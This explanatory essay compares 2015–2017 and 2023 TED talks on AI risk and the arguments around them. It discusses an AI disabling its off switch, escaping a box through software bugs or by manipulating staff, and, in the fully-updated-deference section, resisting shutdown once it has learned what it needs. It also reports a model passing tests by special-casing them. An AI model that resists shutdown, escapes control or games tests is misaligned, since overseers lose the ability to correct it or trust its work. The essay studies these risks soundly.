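# TED talks on AI risk: 2015 to 2017 compared with 2023

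## The talks compared, and what happened between 2017 and 2023

Between 2015 and 2017, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the neuroscientist Sam Harris and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in TED talks that machines smarter than people could be dangerous. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, TED returned to the subject with other speakers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the problem for two decades, expected such machines to kill everyone. The physicist Max Tegmark thought people could still prevent that, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus worried more about the AI that people were already using.

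The talks came in two waves, the first from 2015 to 2017 and the second in 2023. They are useful to compare because the format stayed much the same while AI changed enormously. The two waves differ on how soon the danger will come and what to do about it. But most of the speakers were different, so a change in the message doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

### What TED is

TED (Technology, Entertainment and Design) is an American nonprofit that runs conferences of short talks, which speakers usually rehearse for weeks. TED's blurb under the video of Bostrom's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015) gives the limit as "18 minutes (or less)". People pay to attend. House of Beautiful Business' *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI* puts the audience at 1,800 for TED2023, that year's main conference in Vancouver. Weeks or months later, TED releases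 the recordings free online, where they reach a very large audience. Any laughter on a recording comes from the people in the room.

TED also runs other events. Harris spoke at TEDSummit, a gathering for people already involved with TED, and Tegmark spoke at TED AI, a one-day conference in San Francisco. TEDx events use TED's name, but local organisers run them independently.

### The vocabulary

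Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do roughly all the mental tasks a person can. A chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays. In his TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom used an older phrase, human-level machine intelligence, which he defined as the ability to do "almost any job at least as well as an adult human" (quoted from TED's subtitles on Amara, a captioning site). A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, including scientific research.

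The step from AGI to superintelligence might be quick, and the usual argument for this is the intelligence explosion. Designing AI is a mental task, so a machine that did it better than its human designers could design a better successor. That successor could do the same, and each round might take less time than the one before. This is a conjecture, and the process would slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the machines' ability to find them.

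The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. TED's biography of Bostrom quotes Good's best-known line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", but credits the thought to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The biography leaves out the end of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

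The talks are about that condition. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what people want. It is hard because a machine acts on the goal its builders gave it, which may not be the one they intended, and because a system that behaves well in familiar situations may not do so in new ones. The name is fairly recent. Bostrom called much the same task the "control problem", and Russell called it the "value alignment problem". Yudkowsky said in 2023 that his own work on "what we would now call" alignment began in 2001.

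### From AlphaGo to GPT-4

Bostrom had led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005, and *Superintelligence* had come out the year before he spoke at TED2015. He was arguing about machines that did not yet exist. His examples of what AI could do at the time were translating between languages and playing Atari games, and he said AI was still nowhere near the human ability to learn and plan across different fields. That autumn, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) remarked that AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door.

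The first event that changed this picture came during the first wave of talks. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. Many specialists had expected such a win to take another decade.

Harris gave *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016) three months later. He was an outsider whom the argument had persuaded, with a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA, and was best known for his books and podcast. Russell, who followed at TED2017, is an AI researcher and a professor at Berkeley. On the page for his talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), TED writes that he "wrote the standard text on AI". By February 2017, TED had also put online an opposing talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI* (2017), by the software engineer Grady Booch.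 TED describes it as an answer to fears inspired by science fiction.

In June 2017, two months after Russell spoke, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind most of what followed. A transformer takes in a whole stretch of text at once and learns which words are relevant to each other. Earlier language networks mostly worked through text word by word, which made them slow to train. A transformer can do much of that work in parallel, so developers could train it on far more text.

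OpenAI used the design for its GPT models, which learn by predicting the next word. It found that larger models trained on more text picked up abilities they hadn't been separately trained for, such as translation and simple arithmetic. This matters because Bostrom had said that AI lacked generality. Few people outside the field noticed these abilities at first. When Tegmark gave an earlier TED talk in 2018, his examples of AI's recent progress included backflipping robots, computer-generated faces and Go, according to the subtitles on Amara.

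The public noticed these models after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on one of them. Dücker (2024), in *Insights from TED's first AI conference*, attributes its very fast spread partly to the free version, which let anyone try it on homework, poems or recipes. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Later that month Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter, which it now calls "our pause letter", asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. TED2023 opened on 17 April, less than five weeks after GPT-4 came out.

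### The speakers of 2023

Marcus (2024), in *TED, AI, and the test of time*, calls 2023 the first year AI was a central focus at TED, and Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reported that AI dominated the early part of the conference. Most of the AI speakers shared one session. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, demonstrated what GPT-4 could do. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the same audience that such systems were "shockingly stupid" about common sense, as Cool Hunting reported. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, author and entrepreneur, gave the talk *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), about misinformation and the need for a global body to regulate AI.

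Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, gave the most alarming and least rehearsed of these talks. He was a late addition, and told the audience that he had learned he was needed the Friday before and had six minutes and no slides. Other accounts roughly agree. MediaPost reports that Chris Anderson, who ran TED, told the audience the invitation had gone out just days before. VC Cafe reports that the invitation came a week before the conference and that Yudkowsky read the talk from his phone.

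Tegmark spoke six months later, on 17 October, at TED AI. In his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum held the following week, he describes himself as a professor of physics at MIT and as president and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Dücker, who was in the audience at TED AI, counted more than thirty talks that day and found no consensus on safety. Andrew Ng, co-founder of the online education company Coursera, told the same audience that the world needed more AI and rejected a moratorium.

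### Dates, lengths and views

The table lists the three talks from the first wave and the three from the second that deal most directly with risk. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Speaker | Event and filming date | Online release | Length | Views on TED's site | Views on YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | TED2015, March 2015 | 27 April 2015 (YouTube) | 16:31 | 4,632,705 (undated) | 2.7 million (by June 2026) |
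| Harris | TEDSummit, June 2016 | 29 September 2016; YouTube, 19 October 2016 | about 15 min | 6,197,515 (May 2024) | 3.7 million (by June 2026) |
| Russell | TED2017, April 2017 | – | 17:35 | – | – |
| Marcus | TED2023, April 2023 | – | 14:02 | 1,519,061 (July 2024) | – |
| Yudkowsky | TED2023, April 2023 | 11 July 2023 (podcast) | 10:32 | – | – |
| Tegmark | TED AI, 17 October 2023 | 22 December 2023 (podcast) | 10:16 (podcast) | – | – |

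The two columns of views should not be added together or compared, because the same person may have watched in both places, and TED and YouTube may count views differently. Dates also affect comparisons within a column. An older copy of TED's page for Harris shows 5,024,015 views, over a million fewer than in May 2024. The TED figure for Bostrom comes from a similar undated copy, so it is probably too low by now. On YouTube, where the counts for Bostrom and Harris come from the same month, Harris is ahead by about a million.

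Marcus's lower total is weak evidence of whether interest in the subject had faded. His talk was fifteen months old when TED's counter showed 1.5 million views, while Harris's was almost eight years old.

TED's playlist *Artificial intelligence* lists Yudkowsky's *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023) at 10:32 and Marcus's talk at 14:02, but both times include an exchange with Anderson. Yudkowsky's talk itself ends before the six-minute mark. Tegmark's *How to keep AI under control* (2023) runs to 10:16 in its podcast edition, while Bostrom spoke alone for more than sixteen minutes. Yudkowsky said on stage that he had no time for the technical part of his case and told listeners which of his essays to look up. When his talk omits an argument that Bostrom made, the most likely reason is that he had less time.

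### The transcripts

The wording of Bostrom's and Harris's talks comes from TED's own transcripts. TED's staff edited Bostrom's subtitles and marked the sounds in the room. The subtitles on Amara mark three bursts of laughter, all in the first seventy seconds, then a choking noise when Bostrom shows where the human off switch is, and applause at the end. Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, sets out the same three principles as his talk at much greater length, so it is a useful check on a talk of under eighteen minutes.

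The record for the second wave is rougher. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, produced the transcript of Yudkowsky's talk that circulated online. It contains only words and omits the laughter and standing ovation that people who watched the recording described, so comparing the number of laughs in it and in Bostrom's subtitles would give a false result. A reader made a separate transcript of the questions that followed the talk by tidying YouTube's automatic captions. That transcript notes applause and a laugh, but it quotes Yudkowsky as calling an AI's possible wants "strange and scrutable", where he must have said "inscrutable".

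Kekenet, a language-learning site, has Tegmark's closing words in English and Chinese. Its text calls a software tool "Daphne", almost certainly a mishearing of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Mistakes like this make individual words unreliable, but the substance is reliable. Dücker's notes from the hall agree with the Kekenet text on Tegmark's main point, that most of the benefits people hope for from AI do not require superintelligence.

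In early May 2023, about two months before the official release of Yudkowsky's talk, an unrelated TEDx channel put a recording of it on YouTube, probably by accident. The video soon became private, but copies were already circulating, and much of the early argument about the talk, including complaints about its delivery, dates from those days. Some of the people arguing thought the talk was from a local TEDx event, but Yudkowsky gave it on the main TED stage in Vancouver.

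## Bostrom and Harris: why smarter machines could be dangerous whenever they arrive

Bostrom and Harris each argued that people will probably build machines much smarter than themselves, and that such machines could be dangerous even if nobody built them to do harm. Bostrom mentioned a survey of experts on the likely date, but both arguments, if sound, apply whether the machines are built in 2030 or 2130.

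### Brains and circuits

Bostrom began with how unusual the present is. If the Earth were one year old, he said, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. Technology is the immediate cause. To explain the cause behind it, he showed the faces of Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned 200 symbols, and Edward Witten, a leading string theorist. Their brains are basically the same, though Witten's is larger and perhaps wired a little differently. The differences can't be very complicated, because evolution builds complicated mechanisms slowly and has had only about 250,000 generations since the two species' last common ancestor. So fairly minor changes led, in the words of the Amara subtitles, "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles". He argued that another change in whatever does the thinking could matter just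 as much.

Bostrom (2009) already held this view in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He credited human dominance to brains, not muscles or teeth, and called brainpower arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

One objection is that it takes a whole civilisation, not just a brain, to build something like a missile. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk in Zagreb, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski pointed out that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island. This is a good reason to doubt that one clever machine could invent everything alone. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's comparison, because bonobos have never accumulated anything like human technology. A new machine would also have existing human knowledge to draw on. The language models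 that came later learned from a large share of what people have written down.

Bostrom next argued from physics, comparing the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer. The last column of the table below is derived from his figures.

| | Brain | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals per second | about 200 per neuron | a billion or more per transistor | about 5 million |
| Speed of a signal | 100 metres per second at most | up to the speed of light | about 3 million |
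| Size | must fit inside a skull | a warehouse or larger | – |

These ratios show that evolution stopped far short of what physics allows, but they don't mean that a computer would think millions of times faster than a person. A transistor does far less each time it switches than a neuron does each time it fires, and a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once.

The best-known reply to this argument came out in April 2017, the month Russell spoke at TED. Kelly (2017), an essay by the founding executive editor of *Wired*, set out five "heresies" against the idea of a superhuman AI. One concerns the computer scientists' view that any general-purpose computer can run any computation. Kelly noted that this assumes unlimited time and memory. In real time the material matters, and he concluded that only something close to living tissue would think much like a human. He may be right,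 but Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine that thinks like a human. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), observed that superintelligence could exist even if all five heresies were true, because it only has to outperform people.

### Past the human level

Bostrom said most people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein or Witten. His own line started at zero, and humans occupied only a tiny stretch of it. AI would take many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. But "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," he said. AI would pass Witten moments later, because his brain and the village idiot's are nearly identical.

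Kelly denied that intelligence can be ranked along a single line. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus from least to most intelligent, he argued, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. If intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, he concluded, "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Princeton CITP's blog responded with a comparison to baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, yet every major-league center fielder is better at it than the blog's author, because each of them is better at every part. Similarly, a machine could be smarter than people by being better at every ability that makes up intelligence.

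That answer defends the idea of superintelligence, but not Bostrom's image of a train speeding past the human level. If machines overtake people one ability at a time, as the Princeton post went on to say, there is no single moment when they pass that level. GPT-4 had impressive skills but sometimes failed at common sense, which looked much more like this uneven progress than like Bostrom's line.

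Kelly's claim that no mind, human or artificial, can be general-purpose has held up less well. He expected specialised systems to always outperform one that does a bit of everything. He wrote this two months before the transformer was introduced, which led to the far more general GPT models.

Whether the last stretch would be quick is a different matter, and here Bostrom's book is more careful than his talk. It expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction:

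dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort and skill that go into improving it ("optimisation power"), and R is how hard the next improvement is to find ("recalcitrance"). Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, O grows along with I. If R then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows at a constant rate. If R rises faster than that, growth slows.

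Critics have mostly argued that R rises quickly. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) examined this part of the book and concluded that a machine can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself, because good predictions also need data. Ray Kurzweil, famous for predicting rapid change, told Kelly that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing and complexity, so exponential effort produces steady progress. Cegłowski added that neural networks have no obvious part to adjust, and that developers had been improving them by training them on more data.

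These objections don't rule out an intelligence explosion. A machine wouldn't have to modify its own network, because it could do the engineers' job of designing the next one, as Good originally proposed, and it could collect data too. The objections do show that "a few moments later" was a guess, but the argument depends on that speed less than the train metaphor suggests. A machine that took ten years to go from village idiot to Witten would still end up beyond Witten, though people would have ten years to notice and fix problems.

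### Harris's three assumptions

Harris took a shorter route. He described two doors. Behind the first, people stop improving computers for good, and he thought it would take something like a nuclear war or an asteroid to bring that about. Behind the second, they carry on until the machines are smarter than they are and start improving themselves. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, he said, has to reject at least one of three assumptions:

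1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. People are not at the peak of intelligence, and probably not near it.

Harris supported the first assumption by pointing to the brain, which is made of atoms and can think. He supported the second by pointing to how badly people want cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He called the third the crucial insight and illustrated it with a line of increasing intelligence that ran from a chicken, through the audience, to the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many consider the smartest person who ever lived. He said the line very likely extends well beyond von Neumann.

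Kelly asked how anyone knows that. He argued that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity have limits, so intelligence probably does too, and asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Humans could be at the maximum, but that would be an odd coincidence. Human brain size depends partly on birth canals and food supplies, which have nothing to do with how clever a mind can be. Even Cegłowski, who thought the fear of superintelligence was silly, granted this point. Before engines existed, a cheetah might have looked like the fastest thing possible on land, but a motorcycle is faster, and evolution had no direct path to one.

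Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, presented Harris's three assumptions as enough to make superintelligent AI inevitable. They are very nearly enough, but Harris also has to assume that progress won't fade out below the human level. He said the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will lead to superintelligence eventually. Strictly, this is false, because a machine that gains half a point, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, will improve forever and never gain a whole point. But brains prove that the human level is possible, and AI's progress since 2016 has shown no sign of such a ceiling.

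The bigger gap in Harris's argument is between superintelligence and danger, because none of the three assumptions is about goals. A machine could be a thousand times smarter than von Neumann and still do exactly what people want. Harris needs a fourth premise, that the machine's goals will differ from people's in some way that matters. He stated one before listing the other three, saying that machines could become so competent that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us". He supported it by comparing this to how people treat ants. People don't hate ants and will step over them on the pavement, but they wipe them out without a second thought when ants are in the way of a new building.

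Harris's ant analogy illustrates what can happen when a strong creature's goals conflict with a weak one's, but it doesn't show that machines' goals will conflict with ours. Ants didn't design people, whereas engineers will at least try to choose a machine's goals, so Harris's argument needs a reason to expect the engineers to fail.

Some of the dangers he described come from other people, so they don't depend on the fourth premise. Even if the first superintelligence did exactly what its owners told it to, it could put nearly everyone out of work and make a few people extremely rich. A government that heard a rival was about to switch one on might also attack first.

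### A week at a million times human speed

Harris also argued that a machine wouldn't have to be smarter than its makers to outpace them. His example was a machine only as smart as an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, so the machine should think a million times faster than the researchers. In one week it would do a million weeks of thinking, or about 19,000 years, which Harris rounded up to 20,000. By the same reckoning, a company six months ahead of its rivals would be 500,000 years ahead.

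The arithmetic is correct, but the factor of a million is a ratio between the speeds of individual components, like the ones in Bostrom's comparison. A single thought can take many circuit steps. A large language model, for example, performs billions of operations for each word it writes.

Even a mind that ran a million times faster would spend much of its week waiting. Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. An experiment on ageing takes months or years, no matter who designed it, because cells take time to grow. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they are fast because they leave things out, and somebody has to check them against physical processes that run at their usual speed.

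A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. Let w be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for things that can't speed up, and s the speed-up in everything else. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If s is a million and waiting takes up a tenth of the time, research goes about 10 times faster. If waiting takes up a hundredth, it goes about 100 times faster. In a week, Harris's machine would complete about ten weeks of research in the first case and about two years in the second, far less than 19,000 years.

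The same limit applies to AI research, where the experiments are training runs. A machine that thinks faster doesn't make its chips train a new model any faster, and its thinking uses chips that could have been running experiments. That would slow self-improvement, the process that was supposed to be explosive.

Several points weaken the objection. An AI that thinks fast could choose its experiments better and run many of them side by side, and mathematics needs hardly any. Cegłowski thought that an AI would also have to grow up slowly, learning from people at human speed. But language models learned from existing text, and a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for. Kelly himself expected AI to speed up discovery significantly. Harris was asking how people could understand or control such a mind, not how soon it would cure cancer. Planning needs fewer experiments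 than biology does, and a machine that could do even two years of planning in one human working week would be very hard to supervise.

### Why the goals might be wrong

Bostrom gave the argument that Harris left out. He asked the audience to think of intelligence as an optimisation process that "steers the future into a particular set of configurations", rather than picturing Hollywood robots. A chess program, for example, steers games towards positions in which it wins. A superintelligence would be extremely good at steering, but that skill would not determine which future it steered towards.

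Bostrom gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it does amusing or useful things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds that it can meet its goal more effectively by taking control of the world and sticking electrodes into people's facial muscles. An AI with a hard mathematical problem to solve might turn the planet into a giant computer, and it would have a reason to treat people as a threat, because they could stop it before it finished.

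Bostrom called these cartoon examples. Their general lesson was that of the myth of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. If you build something powerful to maximise x, your definition of x has to include everything you care about. Whatever you leave out counts for nothing, so the machine will give up any amount of it for a little more x. A weak machine can't do much damage this way, so the mistake may not show until the machine is strong.

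Philosophers call the idea behind these examples the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's 2012 version, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong reading, that any such pairing could exist in any environment, from a weak reading, that each pairing could exist in at least one environment.

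Cegłowski didn't believe even the weak one. He said complex minds have complex motives, and a machine built to make paperclips (the usual example) would be more likely to write poems about them than to destroy the world for them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a biological version of this objection, arguing that evolution shaped perception, learning and reasoning to help organisms survive, so intelligence came with values built in. The paper calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values. But octopuses are intelligent too, and their values aren't human, so the objection doesn't make a friendly machine more likely, though it does make a single-minded paperclip machine less likely.

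The case for danger rests on two claims, that a superintelligence would escape human control and that any intelligence can have any goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argued that "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape control, a machine needs general intelligence, which covers everything people can do, including thinking about right and wrong. The claim about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at getting whatever you happen to want. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goal, see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and choose a better goal.

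In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replied that the machine would need some standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is the goal it started with. It would therefore choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be the one it already has. It could fully understand moral arguments and still not act on them. He allowed for strange exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine took up nature conservation, and offered a huge number of them if it did, switching goals would produce the most paperclips.

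This reply works for a machine with one clear final goal, but Häggström admitted that people may not have one. He also left open whether there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone wants. If there are, and if understanding them is enough to make a mind obey them, Müller and Cannon could be right, but it would be rash to count on both conditions being met.

The most damaging criticism applies even if the thesis is true. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argued that people go from saying that an AI could have any goal to saying that it is likely to have a bad one, which doesn't follow. Engineers train an AI, test it and try again, rather than choosing its goals at random. The likelihood of a bad goal depends on how well that training works, so it can't be settled by philosophy.

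### Off switches and boxes

Bostrom expected people to reply that we would just turn a dangerous AI off, but he doubted it would be so easy. People may come to depend on the system, as they already depend on the internet, which has no off switch. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to stop humans but never managed it, because humans can see a threat coming and plan around it. A superintelligence could do this much better. It wouldn't need a survival instinct to resist being turned off, because a machine can't reach most goals if it is off. Staying on and getting more resources are useful for almost any goal, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

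He was no more confident about locking an AI inside a secure computer. Software has bugs, and human hackers find them all the time. Even with the network cable disconnected, an AI might manipulate the staff, since human attackers regularly talk employees into handing over their passwords.

Cegłowski thought this gave intelligence too much credit. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, and that the Australian army used machine guns against emus in the 1930s and lost. He also had a brilliant roommate who did nothing but play *World of Warcraft*, and he suggested that a superintelligence might not bother to take over anything either. He was right that being smarter doesn't guarantee winning every contest. But owners do usually get their cats to the vet, and Australia later killed tens of thousands of emus by paying bounties. Bostrom said only that we shouldn't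 be confident of keeping control, and Cegłowski's examples aren't enough to justify that confidence.

### Mis-specified goals in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom's smile example is dated in one respect, because modern language models can explain why someone who wants to smile more doesn't want electrodes. The problem now arises in training, where developers reward a model for results they can measure, which aren't always the results they want. In early 2025, for instance, Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing code that handled only the cases being tested. The goal in training was to pass the tests, but users wanted programs that worked. This is King Midas's mistake on a very small scale, and people could spot and correct it.

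Whether more capable models will make such mistakes steadily or at random is harder to say. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, the same questions at least thirty times each. They then split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias, the consistent part of error, as you would expect if it were pursuing the wrong goal, while one that erratically picks different wrong answers has mostly variance. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as erratic as smaller models or more so, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers concluded that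 future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

That is evidence against Bostrom's picture of a single-minded optimiser, at least for the models of 2025, but much weaker evidence against the Midas problem. Nearly all the tasks had a right answer, such as the correct option in a science quiz or code that passes its tests, so the researchers believed that training had given the models roughly the right goal. Hägele and colleagues divided bias further, into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what people intended. As models become more capable, the first gap and the variance should shrink, but the second gap doesn't, because a better model only gets better at what its training rewarded. The researchers worried that the second gap would come to account for most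 of the error where developers have specified the goal badly.

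## Russell: machines that are unsure what people want

At TED2017, Russell proposed building machines that have no goals of their own, try only to satisfy people's preferences, and are unsure what those preferences are. Another approach would be for developers who keep giving machines slightly wrong goals to get better at writing them.

### Gorillas and coffee

Russell called the general worry "the gorilla problem". A few million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to a more intelligent species, ours. He joked that the gorillas had since met and decided this was a terrible idea. Like Harris's comparison with ants, the analogy doesn't explain why machines would be dangerous. Stopping AI research would remove the worry, but Russell wasn't willing to do that, so he tried to identify exactly what goes wrong.

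Part of Russell's answer was the King Midas problem, which Bostrom had described two years earlier. Russell traced it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, soon after watching a program learn to play checkers better than its creator, Wiener warned that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want.

The other part concerns the off switch. Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch the coffee. Switching it off would prevent that, so the robot has a reason to disable its switch first. Russell said it might also taser the other customers in Starbucks. He asked the audience to remember one thing from his talk, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and to repeat it three times a day.

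Bostrom made the same point, that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. Russell put more weight on how this combines with a wrong objective. A wrong objective is much less dangerous if people can switch the machine off and correct it, but a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop them. He blamed the usual way of designing AI, in which people give a machine a definite objective to pursue.

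### The three principles

Russell wanted to replace that design with one based on three principles:

1. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The robot doesn't know what those preferences are.
3. The robot learns about them mainly by observing the choices people make.

Russell used "preferences" to mean whatever people would want their lives to be like, not a list of virtues. The first principle gives the robot no interest in its own survival, whereas one of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics requires a robot to protect itself. Russell expected the robot's safety to come from the second principle.

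The third principle sounds risky because people often behave badly, but Russell said the robot would learn from people's behaviour without copying it. If a passport official takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, the robot should conclude that he cares about their education, and help with that. People also make mistakes, as Lee Sedol did when he made a move that lost him a game against AlphaGo, though he wanted to win. To work out what people want from what they do, the robot needs a model of how their actions fall short of their wishes. Russell admitted that this model would be very complicated, and much of the later criticism concerns what happens if it is wrong.

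The robot would also have to weigh one person's preferences against another's. In one of Russell's examples, a digital assistant saves its owner's anniversary dinner by delaying the plane of the UN secretary-general, whom the owner was supposed to meet. In another, a household robot refuses to cook for its hungry owner and leaves to help people in South Sudan, who need it more. The assistant gives too much weight to its owner's family, and the robot gives too little. Russell had no formula for the right balance, and said he was looking for help from economists, sociologists and moral philosophers.

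### The off-switch theorem

In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that people might keep control of intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell asked whether a machine would let them, and told the audience he could prove a theorem about this. He said people are "provably better off" with a robot that follows his principles than without one.

The theorem comes from work that Russell did with three colleagues at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot considering a single action. The action has some value U to a human, which is positive if she would want it and negative if she wouldn't. She knows U, but the robot has only a range of guesses. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. If she is rational, she permits the action when U is positive and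 switches the robot off when U is negative. Writing E for the average over the robot's guesses, the three options are worth:

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

The expression max(U, 0) is the larger of U and zero, so its average can't be smaller than the value of either other option. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad.

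Suppose a digital assistant is deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. It estimates a 70% chance that she would love the hotel (utility +10) and a 30% chance that she would hate the expense (utility −15).

| The assistant's choice | She would love it (70%) | She would hate it (30%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | +10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask her | +10 | 0 | 7 |

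Asking is worth 4.5 more than booking at once, because it avoids a 30% chance of losing 15. The assistant lets its owner stop it even without an instinct for obedience, because its goal is to get her what she wants and it learns something new from her answer.

This advantage disappears without the uncertainty. If the assistant is sure she would love the hotel, booking and asking are both worth 10. If it is sure she would hate it, asking and switching off are both worth zero. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, so even a slight inconvenience in asking, or a small chance that she answers wrongly, makes deferring the worse choice.

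People do answer wrongly. If the owner makes a mistake with probability p, whether she would love the hotel or hate it, asking is worth:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × 15 × p = 7 − 11.5p

This stays above 2.5, the value of booking at once, as long as p is below about 0.39. The assistant should thus defer even to somebody who is wrong more than a third of the time, but this tolerance depends on the assistant being very unsure. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example with a more confident assistant, which thinks its owner could get any value from −10 to +90 from the hotel, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so an error rate above about 1.2% makes asking the worse choice.

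A robot's doubt has to match its evidence, so developers can't solve this by making robots as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. In his talk, Russell called the off-switch problem "a very simple example" and a first step. The theorem covers one decision, one person and one proposed action, so his claim that people would be provably better off holds only under those conditions.

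### Anderson's two questions

After the talk, Chris Anderson asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading literature, discovering that knowledge is better than ignorance, and rewriting its own programming. Russell replied that the robot is supposed to learn more about what people want. "It'll only become more certain as it becomes more correct," he said. He added that its designers would make it interpret the evidence properly, for example by understanding that books are biased because they mostly describe kings, princes and elite white men.

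Anderson then asked whether robots could have a single hard-wired law to comply whenever any human tries to switch them off. "Absolutely not," Russell said. He gave the example of a self-driving car taking a five-year-old to preschool, where the child shouldn't be able to switch the car off on the road. He said the robot has to judge how sensible the person is, and should be less willing to let somebody random or malicious switch it off.

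These were good questions. Researchers have since made more technical versions of both into the main objections to Russell's approach.

### A robot that has finished learning

Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed an objection close to Anderson's first question and call it the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers because it has something to learn will have no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. If it can foresee this, it may resist anyone who tries to switch it off before then.

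*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post that includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI has a reason to listen to people, but only because it is unsure about the colour. It could ask them, learn that the answer is red, and then kill everyone and make red paperclips.

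Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out a related weakness in their own game. The robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, they wrote, it might do better to disable the off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

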